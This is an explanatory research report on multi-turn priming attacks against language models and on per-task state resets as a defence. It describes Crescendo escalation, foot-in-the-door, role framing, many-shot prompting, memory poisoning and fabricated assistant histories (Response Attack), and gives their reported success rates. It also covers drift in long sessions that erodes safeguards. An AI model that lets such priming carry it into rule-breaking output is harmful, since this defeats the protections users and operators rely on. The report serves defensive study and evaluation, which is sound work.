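# Multi-turn priming attacks on language models and per-task state isolation as a defence

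## What are a priming attack and a per-task reset?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. Its answer to a request depends on everything it has just read, including earlier turns of the conversation. In a priming attack, the attacker places text in those earlier turns so that the model later does something it would refuse or avoid if the same request arrived on its own. Long conversations can also shift a model's behaviour without an attacker. One defence is a per-task reset, in which the software around the model discards whatever one task left behind before the next begins.

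### Where the memory sits

A model keeps no memory between calls. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. A chat program seems to remember because it stores the transcript and resends it with each new message. When a user types a tenth message, the program sends it along with the nine earlier messages and their replies, and the model processes the whole transcript from the start. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default and instructs developers to send the full history with each request. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless".

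Both companies can also store the transcript for the developer. OpenAI keeps a response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and sets no such limit on its conversation objects, which can contain messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. These services change who stores the history without giving the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of responses as input to each new one. An assistant's memory is therefore in the surrounding software, and resetting the assistant means deleting or withholding data there.

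The transcript is text that the caller supplies. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that they can write such messages themselves. Developers can use this to show the model a sample answer in the right format. A caller can also use it to supply a fabricated history, which presents the model with earlier turns that never took place as if they had.

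### Turns, tasks and state

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output, and it usually includes much more than the visible conversation. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for the assistant's role and rules, appears near the top. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, the system prompt always loads first and the user never sees it, according to Anthropic's documentation. Earlier turns and documents follow the system prompt. If the model is working as an agent, meaning it runs in a loop and can call tools to search the web, open files or send messages, the context also contains tool results, the text those calls return.

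A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. A session is one continuous stretch of use, typically with one transcript. A task is one unit of work with its own request, permissions and end point. A session may contain one task or many, and the software can identify where one ends and the next starts only if someone builds in that boundary.

State means anything left by earlier work that can affect later outputs, including the transcript, files, permissions and saved notes. Many assistants now have shared memory, a store that one task writes to and later tasks read from. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, an Anthropic lesson for ordinary users, gives an example in which someone states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts that note into a new conversation before the user's first message. Anthropic explains that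 Claude Code similarly loads up to 200 lines or 25KB of notes from previous sessions when a new one starts. A new chat may therefore still contain state from earlier work. Summaries can also carry state forward. When a conversation approaches the model's size limit, the program can ask the model to summarise it and then replace the original with the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The summary keeps some of the content of the turns it replaces.

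Per-task isolation means running each task from a fixed clean state, so that earlier tasks cannot influence it. A reset is the act of discarding state at the end of a task. Some notation makes the idea more exact. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several turns, write the reply at turn *t* as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ is the new prompt and Hₜ₋₁ is the list of all earlier prompts and replies. Each reply joins the history and so becomes part of the input to the next one. If the conversation is the only state, a reset empties H at the start of every task. H then begins to fill again from the first turn. For a deployed agent, H would also have to include the files, notes and permissions that outlast a conversation, which makes emptying it a much larger job.

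### A word from psychology

For decades, psychologists have generally used the term "priming" to mean that one event makes a related response easier afterwards. People identify "nurse" as a word more quickly if they have just read "doctor". *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* describes such effects as robust and often replicated, but reports trouble replicating a more ambitious kind, in which the prime is supposed to set a goal. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, warns that even the effects social psychologists call priming are too varied to share a precise set of mechanisms.

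In this report, priming means the effect of earlier text in a language model's context on how the model treats a later request. Models show some of the priming seen in people. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models a sentence to read and the beginning of another to complete. After a sentence of the form "gave the book to the man", the models produced that construction more often than with no preceding sentence, and the effect grew when the second sentence reused a noun from the first.

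Similar outcomes can have different causes, though, and there is direct evidence that priming differs between models and people. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 15 models to sort nouns into living and nonliving things, showing each noun four times with between one and fifteen other items in between. Forty people did a matching version with fewer words. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, did better on repeated words however far apart the repetitions were. In most instruction-tuned models the benefit shrank with distance, and in two of them repetition eventually made performance worse. People's benefit also shrank with distance, but repetition never made them do worse. Neither type of model matched the human pattern, so findings about how long priming lasts in people can't be used to predict how long it lasts in a transcript. These experiments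 also concern grammar and word recognition, which are very different from getting a model to drop a rule.

### Where priming comes from

In the simplest case, a hostile user types the priming turns directly. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send messages and read replies, and cannot see the model's weights, system prompt or safety filters. Each message may look harmless. Early ones collect background information or put the model in a cooperative role, and the forbidden request takes shape only near the end, when the transcript already contains several replies in which the model cooperated.

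An attacker can target an agent without talking to it, by leaving hostile text in a web page, an email or a shared document and waiting for the agent to read it as a tool result. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user here is usually honest and is often the victim.

Priming can also build up unintentionally. A model's accuracy and recall get worse as its context grows, which Anthropic calls context rot in its documentation. Pucci and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who found that surrounding text can inadvertently bias a model's judgements of sentences, and that the bias is stronger in longer contexts. Neither result is about refusals, but both show that a long transcript can change a model's output even when everyone involved is acting in good faith.

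Some defences depend heavily on where the priming text comes from. Banning abusive accounts stops some hostile users but does nothing about poisoned documents, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions will find none in a conversation that has merely drifted. A reset doesn't require identifying the source. Its effect depends on whether the priming text and the request it helps fall in different tasks.

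### An invented example: expense claims

Suppose a company uses an assistant to review expense claims. Under its system prompt, the assistant must reject any claim for a meal over $40 that lacks an itemised receipt. A clerk pastes the claims one after another into a single conversation.

The first claim is for a $46 lunch with no receipt. A note on it reads, "Receipt lost. Finance has been waiving these for the Leeds office." The assistant approves it and remarks that the amount is small and the explanation reasonable. Several later claims carry similar notes. After fourteen claims, the transcript contains five approvals without a receipt, each with a short justification in the assistant's own words. The assistant then approves claim 15, a $610 dinner that also has no receipt and carries only the note, "Same basis as the others."

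Any of the three sources could have produced the same transcript, word for word. The clerk might have written the notes to help get a friend's dinner approved, which would make the clerk a hostile user. The employees might have planted them, in which case the attack arrives in the documents and the clerk doesn't know about it. Or perhaps the Leeds staff are careless with receipts and somebody in finance was once lenient.

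If the software instead starts a fresh context for each claim, the assistant sees only the system prompt, the rule and that claim. Claim 15 is a $610 dinner with no receipt and a note that appeals to "the others", but the context contains no other claims. The assistant rejects it. The difference between the two decisions is carry-over, the change in behaviour on a later task caused by an earlier one.

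The fresh contexts do much less for the first claim. Its note about the Leeds office is part of the claim itself, so the assistant reads it either way and may well approve the lunch again. An employee could also submit one long claim with a dozen attachments and build up the whole pattern of leniency inside it. And if the assistant had saved a note to shared memory saying that Leeds does not need receipts, claim 15 would meet the precedent after all. (When someone arranges this deliberately, it is memory poisoning.)

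A per-task reset is meant to restrict what carries over from one task to another, but it does not prevent priming within a task. Testing this defence requires measuring how often priming works.

### Attack success rates and their judges

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals on which it obtains the forbidden behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes a response and the original harmful request and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a second language model, or a few lines of code that search for phrases such as "I cannot help". Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criterion because the judge is often a poor approximation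 of what the researchers care about.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to calculate an attack success rate. An attacker gets up to K attempts at each goal, and the goal counts as a success if the judge returns 1 for any of them. The rate is therefore a share of goals, and it can be far higher than the share of bad responses. With 50 goals and four attempts at each, ten bad responses spread over ten different goals are 5% of the responses but give an attack success rate of 20%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At *p* = 0.01, the same attack has a 1% chance of success with one attempt and about 60% with ninety.

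The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword judge, which checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. To find out which judge was wrong, the researchers read a set of 50 final responses from one of the models. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. A trained classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7% and an attack using nested fiction at zero, while the language-model judge scored the nested-fiction attack at 37.3%.

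Published success rates for multi-turn attacks also depend on the judge and the limits placed on the attack, so ranking attacks by these rates can be badly misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, one attack had a success rate of 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Another attack's rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when the researchers limited it to ten exchanges with the model instead of 50 and stopped it from starting over after a failure. When all five attacks had the same limits and the same three judges, the one whose published rate on GPT-4o ranked fourth came first.

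Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities. They liken failing the first condition to comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Papers often fail it because each reports the best variant of its own attack, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that two such results may not be comparable if one attack is much more sensitive to its settings than the other. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and declined to calculate any pooled effect because the benchmarks, threat models and judges differed too much.

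A 70% rate in one paper and a 40% rate in another are therefore very weak evidence of which attack is stronger or which defence is weaker. The useful figure for a reset is the difference between the rates with and without the earlier turns in the context, measured within one study using the same goals, model, judge and number of attempts.

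## How do earlier turns change what a model does later?

A model computes each reply from the whole transcript, but this doesn't explain why a series of harmless-looking turns would make a refusal less likely, how many turns that takes, or whether the change is gradual or sudden. Some researchers study these questions by fitting equations to the answers models give as their context grows. Others examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a conversation.

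### Conditioning on the transcript

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. If a reply r consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, its probability given a history H and a new request q is

p(r | H, q) = p(w₁ | H, q) × p(w₂ | H, q, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | H, q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model computes the probability of each new token from the conversation history, using a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model scores how well every earlier token matches it, then averages the earlier tokens, weighted by those scores. A sentence from forty turns ago can therefore affect the next word directly.

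Once the reply is complete, it becomes part of H, so a chance outcome can affect later replies. Suppose the expense assistant has a 10% chance of approving the first doubtful claim. In about one conversation in ten, H will contain the assistant's own approval when the model decides each later claim, and in the rest it will contain a rejection. Two clerks who paste in the same claims can therefore end up with assistants that behave quite differently.

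Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the effect of context as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is a question, y is the answer, c is whatever context has accumulated and ∅ is an empty context. Carry-over is the difference between the two sides. A complete reset replaces c with ∅, and because the conversation never changed the weights, the model goes back to exactly its original distribution of answers. If a later task still shows carry-over, some text or other state must have survived the reset.

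### Earlier turns as evidence

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context, helps explain why cooperative turns should lead to more cooperation, which conditioning alone doesn't explain. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model will usually translate the fourth. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. During training, the model learns many patterns that text can follow, and the context provides evidence about which of them applies. On this view, a transcript full of compliant answers is evidence that the assistant in this conversation complies.

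Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the thing is true than if it is false. For example, an invented model has a "permissive mode" in which it answers requests it would normally refuse. The probability that the model is in this mode is 0.001 at the start of a conversation, and each priming turn multiplies the odds by 3.

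| Priming turns so far | Odds of permissive mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.87 |

Every turn provides the same amount of evidence, but the first three together raise the probability by less than three percentage points, while the sixth raises it by more than twenty. A reset returns the odds to 0.001. If the same eight turns were split into four two-turn tasks, with a reset after each, the probability would never reach 1%. Resets don't lower the starting odds, so they don't hinder an attacker who can fit all eight turns into one task.

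Real models follow a similar curve. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as someone with a particular outlook would. Three of the five outlooks were psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way. It rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, and this equation described it well:

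log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. The team also added a fixed vector to the model's internal activity (activation steering), which in effect changed b and shifted the whole curve towards fewer or more examples. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The equation also predicted the crossover, the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes more likely than the old, with a correlation of 0.97.

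The invented example assumed that every turn counts equally. If the exponent α is 0.3 and the first turn still triples the odds, the probability passes one half at the fourteenth turn, rather than at the seventh as in the table. Repetition yields diminishing returns, so a table like the one above will overstate how fast an attacker progresses by repeating the same kind of turn.

A similar pattern appears in Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study from Anthropic that filled a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The researchers found that

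−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = Cn^(−α) + K

The left-hand side measures how unlikely the harmful reply is, averaged over requests, so smaller values are worse for safety. C sets the starting level, α (a different exponent from the one above) sets how fast examples take effect, and K is a floor. For example, if C is 16, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the left-hand side is 8 with 4 examples, which means the harmful reply has a typical probability of about 0.0003. With 64 examples, the left-hand side falls to 2 and the probability rises to about 0.14. With 256, they are 1 and about 0.37.

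The same kind of law held on ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which Anil and colleagues take as some evidence that the attack exploits the model's general ability to learn from context. Removing that ability would make the model much less useful. In their tests, standard safety training lowered the starting probability of a harmful reply but did not change the exponent, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer prompt. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, and newer safety training may have a different effect. If the finding still holds, a reset complements training, because training lowers the starting probability and the reset keeps n small.

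The Bayesian account, in which a model infers what kind of conversation it is in, is a good summary of how behaviour changes with evidence but much less secure as a description of what the model computes. In one supporting result, examples of compliance from many harmful topics made a model comply on a topic that none of them covered, whereas examples from a single other topic did not. This is roughly what one would expect if varied examples are better evidence of general permissiveness. But Anil and colleagues also derived power laws in a simplified model from induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what followed it, so a curve of the expected shape can't show that a model is weighing hypotheses. Bigelow and colleagues tested only small models, of at most 9 billion parameters, with examples that all pointed the same way. Their equation also fits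 averages over many prompts better than individual answers.

### What a multi-turn attack looks like inside the model

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers what kind of text the model is processing. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used probes to study Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own replies. In one of their conversations, the attacker asks about Finland's defences in the Winter War, then about homemade weapons, then about Molotov cocktails, and finally about how the Finns made them.

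The team studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's activations when they resemble those of harmful output. They trained probes on harmless and harmful single-turn exchanges, and the probes told the two apart with more than 99% accuracy. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful attacks and fed it back to the models unchanged, varying only how many of the preceding turns they included.

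Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probes classified fewer of a reply's tokens as harmful when they included more of the earlier turns. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, though not in a conversation about firearms. When they placed the same reply after a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the probes classified considerably more of its tokens as harmful. They suggest that because no single Crescendo message contains an openly harmful request, the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless text and nothing triggers a refusal. This would also explain why circuit breakers protect less well against Crescendo than against single-turn attacks. Earlier work had found that they reduced the success of single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original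 model.

To test whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier replies itself, the team put the whole history into one user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's turns. The probe results were nearly identical. They then blocked the influence of the assistant's earlier replies on the final one. In some conversations, the probes then rated the final reply as more harmful, which means that the earlier replies had been helping the attack, but in others little changed. The transcript's content seems to matter more than who wrote it, which fits with the fact that fabricated histories can work at all.

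The experiment used five conversations, all with one type of attack, on a small model from 2024 and its modified twin. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that the probes may be detecting some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness. Because the reply was fixed, the experiment can't show how often the model would have refused with a shorter history. Still, the drop after one added turn is a reason to distrust partial resets. Software that discards most of a conversation but keeps the latest exchange for continuity may also keep much of the effect.

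### The Assistant Axis

A second line of work examines whether the model is still in its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, roughly measures how close the model is to its default persona. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to produce harmful answers when a prompt told them to adopt a harmful persona. A later study, *Many Are My Names* (2026), builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that it is the only correct direction for the Assistant.

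To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Qwen, Gemma and Llama stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The largest departures went with messages in which the simulated users, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak, disclosed emotional distress, asked the model to write in a particular author's voice, or pressed it to describe its inner experience.

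For a reset, it matters whether the model's position on the axis depends on accumulated drift or on the latest user message. Lu and colleagues conclude that it depends most strongly on the latest message. They found that the message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

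If so, some drift should disappear by itself when a user moves from an emotional conversation to a spreadsheet. A reset would add little in that case, and it would also do little if the new task's first message itself caused drift. But the analysis can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history as cleanly as the percentages suggest. Nearly every message in a therapy-like conversation is emotional, so the latest one is also a clue to the earlier ones, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that users' messages depend on the conversation so far.

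Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of earlier turns. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining role instructions with unrelated questions, then followed each with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the opening turn had moved the model from the Assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers on the second turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Because the second messages were the same throughout, the differences had to come from the opening. Some of the effect is due to the role instruction, which was still in the context. The role's content also mattered, as "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

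Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the drift directly, with a technique they call activation capping. At selected layers, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 2, the software moves it up by 3. If the model is already at 6, nothing happens. In Qwen and Llama this reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

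Unlike a reset, capping can act in the middle of a task. But it requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through an API can't add it. The 60% figure comes from prompts that explicitly assign a persona. A gradual attack made up of ordinary questions might never move the model far from the Assistant end, in which case capping would have no effect.

### Drift with no attacker

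OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. Since the weights don't change, this must mean the training has less influence on the replies once the context is long. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

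Geng and colleagues measured unplanned change more systematically. They asked a model a question, gave it an activity that added text to its context, and asked again. In the debate and persuasion conditions, the model spent ten rounds discussing a moral dilemma or whether to answer a safety-related request with another model. In the reading and research conditions, it read political texts, or searched for material itself, before answering questions on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

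| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Debate shifted the positions of every model tested in both conditions more than reading did. However, the conditions used different questions, so some of the gap may come from political opinions being harder to shift. Grok 4, which was tested only on reading and research, changed 27.2% of its positions after reading. The researchers also had the models choose between tools, where each choice implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate and about 10% after reading or research.

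The debate figures are not rates of safety failure, because Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused. A change could mean that a cautious model gave way or that a permissive one became more careful. In both debate and persuasion, another party was trying hard to change the model's answer, although no attacker was seeking a forbidden output. The reading and research conditions are better evidence of what ordinary use does, and their effects are smaller.

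All of these models date from 2025, and by May 2026 OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. The closest work from 2026 measures other things, but it finds drift in newer models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates with models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Two copies of the same model tended to end up in a characteristic style whatever the topic. When different models debated, their influence on each other was unequal. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The drift in these debates therefore depended on the partner model as well as the number of turns.

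In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long sessions of real work, mostly programming with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of staged debates. They copied the context at various points, asked each copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model replied after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session.

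Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after a real session than after filler of the same length, on a four-point scale (0 to 3) of how assistant-like their answers were. Length alone therefore can't explain the gap. Material from unrelated sessions, or the same session in shuffled order, had a comparable effect, which suggests that the drift comes from the general character of the text rather than from particular events in it. Compacting the session into a summary did not reliably remove the drift, and in one session the gap persisted through five compactions. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored its usual manner, but results with control messages that lacked the reminder suggest that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

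Ding and colleagues claim only to have measured changes in manner, such as naming a favourite programming language, which is very different from helping with a crime. The practical effects they found were modest. Some models were more likely to ignore an instruction to output a single command, and their answers got longer. These findings could be compatible with the Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues, although they seem to conflict with its finding that coding kept models close to their default. Lu and colleagues looked at activations during conversations of at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after sessions with up to thousands of steps. A model could remain a competent coding assistant and still answer a personal question less guardedly.

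Earlier turns can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but worrying after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make these connections and reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not publish the rates before and after, so the figures don't show how much of the problem remains. A reset would delete the earlier warning signs along with any priming.

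### Gradual or abrupt change

In the Bayesian account, the evidence builds up gradually while the behaviour can change abruptly. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the arithmetic of attention. They represent good output by a vector B, bad output by a vector D and each earlier piece of the conversation by a vector Pᵢ. The dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they align. Their approximate formula for the number of good outputs before the first bad one is

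n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, where T is a scaling constant. The numerator adds up how much each earlier piece favours good output over bad. The denominator represents the pull towards bad output that each further good output adds. If the denominator is negative, good output can be stable and the model need not tip at all.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with the two-dimensional vectors B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral prompt A = (0.4, −0.3). With T set to 1 and two copies of A as the conversation so far, the formula gives a tipping point of 2. Adding two pieces of text that lean towards D, each (0.2, 0.2), lowers it to 1, while adding two that lean away, each (−0.2, −0.2), raises it to 4. Earlier text can bring the change forward or delay it, and the output doesn't show the change until it happens.

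The evidence for this formula is thin. It was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, but always predicting an immediate bad answer would have been right in 13, so very few cases tested its account of delayed tipping. The models, which included GPT-2 from 2019, had between 124 and 410 million parameters, very small by current standards. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends the comparison to models of up to 12 billion parameters, which is still small.

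In other studies, models changed early, gradually or both. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Claude's stated positions shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, while their choices of tools kept changing as the conversation went on. Ding and colleagues often found the full drift at the earliest point they measured, and it grew little afterwards. The smooth curves in the Assistant Axis study are averages over many conversations, which can hide sudden changes. If a hundred conversations each changed suddenly at a different turn, their average would still change gradually.

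Most of these findings fit a pattern in which the effect of priming builds gradually but behaviour changes abruptly. The number of turns before the change varies too much between models and subjects to serve as a safety limit. Watching the replies for early signs of trouble isn't reliable either. In the invented example, the probability that the model is in its permissive mode is only 20% after five priming turns, but 87% after eight. A reset after the fifth turn would prevent this rise, while one after the eighth would come too late for that task.

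## What forms do priming attacks take, and how often do they succeed?

Priming attacks differ mainly in what the attacker puts into the earlier turns. That might be harmless background, a series of small concessions, a role for the model to play, many examples of compliance, or a reply the model never gave. Real attacks often combine these. The differences affect whether a reset helps, because a reset can interrupt a conversation between tasks but can't remove a history that arrives with the harmful request.

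### Escalation, commitment and roles

Crescendo, the attack behind the earlier Molotov cocktail conversation, is the best-known form of gradual escalation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced it in 2024. When the model refuses, the attacker goes back and tries a milder message. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) cites early success rates of 98% against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro. The method succeeds much less often against newer models under tighter limits and stricter judges.

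The foot-in-the-door attack is based on the idea from social psychology that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker plans a series of requests, each slightly more serious than the last, and if the model refuses one, the attacker inserts an easier request before it. The invented expense assistant followed the same path from approving a $46 lunch to approving a $610 dinner. In principle, Crescendo relies on the content of the model's replies, while foot-in-the-door relies on its record of agreeing. The two are hard to separate in a real transcript because a model that agrees also produces content.

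An attacker can also assign the model a role, or set up a professional situation in which the forbidden content would seem normal. *Into the Gray Zone* describes Jargon, a multi-turn attack that presents the conversation as safety research. It succeeded more than 93% of the time across seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Discussing jailbreak research made the models more permissive about every category of harm. The models' activations fell between those for harmless and harmful requests, which fits the earlier finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that Crescendo keeps a model's activations in a region associated with harmless text.

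Escalation, foot-in-the-door and role assignment all work through an ordinary chat window because the model writes its own replies. The attacker therefore has to work with those replies, including refusals. Assigning a role takes the least preparation because the attacker can do it in the same message as the request.

### Ready-made histories

Many-shot prompting, which Anil and colleagues studied, puts all its invented examples of compliance into one prompt, so the attacker needs only a chat window that accepts long messages. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight models and found an average success rate of 6.7%, with no successes on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3 8B. They think long lists of explicit examples tend to trigger safety filters. But they used 128 examples for most models and only 16 for the two Llama 3 models, which have short contexts.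 Anil and colleagues found that the attack keeps getting stronger as the number of examples grows, so these results don't rule out success with longer prompts.

Fabricated history can be much shorter. Miao and colleagues report that Russinovich and Salem made up an earlier turn in which the model appeared to agree to share sensitive information. Meng and colleagues inserted agreeable replies and then prompted the model to continue.

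An attacker needs control of the message history to insert a false reply as a proper assistant message. Developer interfaces commonly give callers that control, but consumer chat windows normally don't. An attacker without it can still paste an imitation of a conversation into a single message, which works nearly as well.

| What the earlier turns supply | Typical attack | Author of the assistant's earlier replies | Access the attacker needs |
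|---|---|---|---|
| Background that leads towards the goal | Crescendo | The model | Chat window |
| A series of small concessions | Foot-in-the-door | The model | Chat window |
| A role or professional setting | Persona attacks, Jargon | The model | Chat window |
| Many examples of compliance | Many-shot prompting | The attacker | Chat window that accepts long messages |
| A reply the model never gave | Response Attack | The attacker | Control of the history, or a chat window for the pasted version |

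### Response Attack

Miao and colleagues' attack is the most thoroughly analysed example of fabricated history. The attacker uses a second model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, to rewrite a request so that it appears to have a legitimate purpose, and then to answer it. The attacker places that answer in the conversation history as though the target model had written it, then asks the target a follow-up question that builds on the answer.

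The attack has a direct and a scaffolding version. In the direct version, the invented reply already contains harmful information, and the attacker uses the follow-up to ask for something further, such as a different method. In the scaffolding version, the invented reply is only an outline, which the attacker then asks the target model to complete. In both versions the target produces just one reply, so the attacker doesn't have to coax it through a conversation.

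The researchers tested both versions on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. With up to three invented dialogues per goal, the direct version succeeded on an average of 94.8% of goals across the eight models, from 92.5% on Llama 3 8B to 96.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scaffolding version averaged 89.1%. The strongest of nine rival methods, ActorAttack, reached 82.8%. It is a multi-turn attack that approaches its goal through related people and things. *Response Attack* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports success rates of 95% or higher for the direct attack on every model under each of two other judges.

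When Miao and colleagues allowed only one dialogue per goal instead of three, the direct version's average success rate fell from 94.8% to 78.8%, so the extra attempts added 16 percentage points. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have reached 1 − (1 − 0.788)³, or about 99%. The lower actual rate suggests that some goals are harder to achieve than others.

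The researchers then removed or changed parts of the attack, still with one dialogue per goal.

| What the target model received | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| The full direct attack | 78.8 |
| The invented reply and follow-up, without the opening request | 75.6 |
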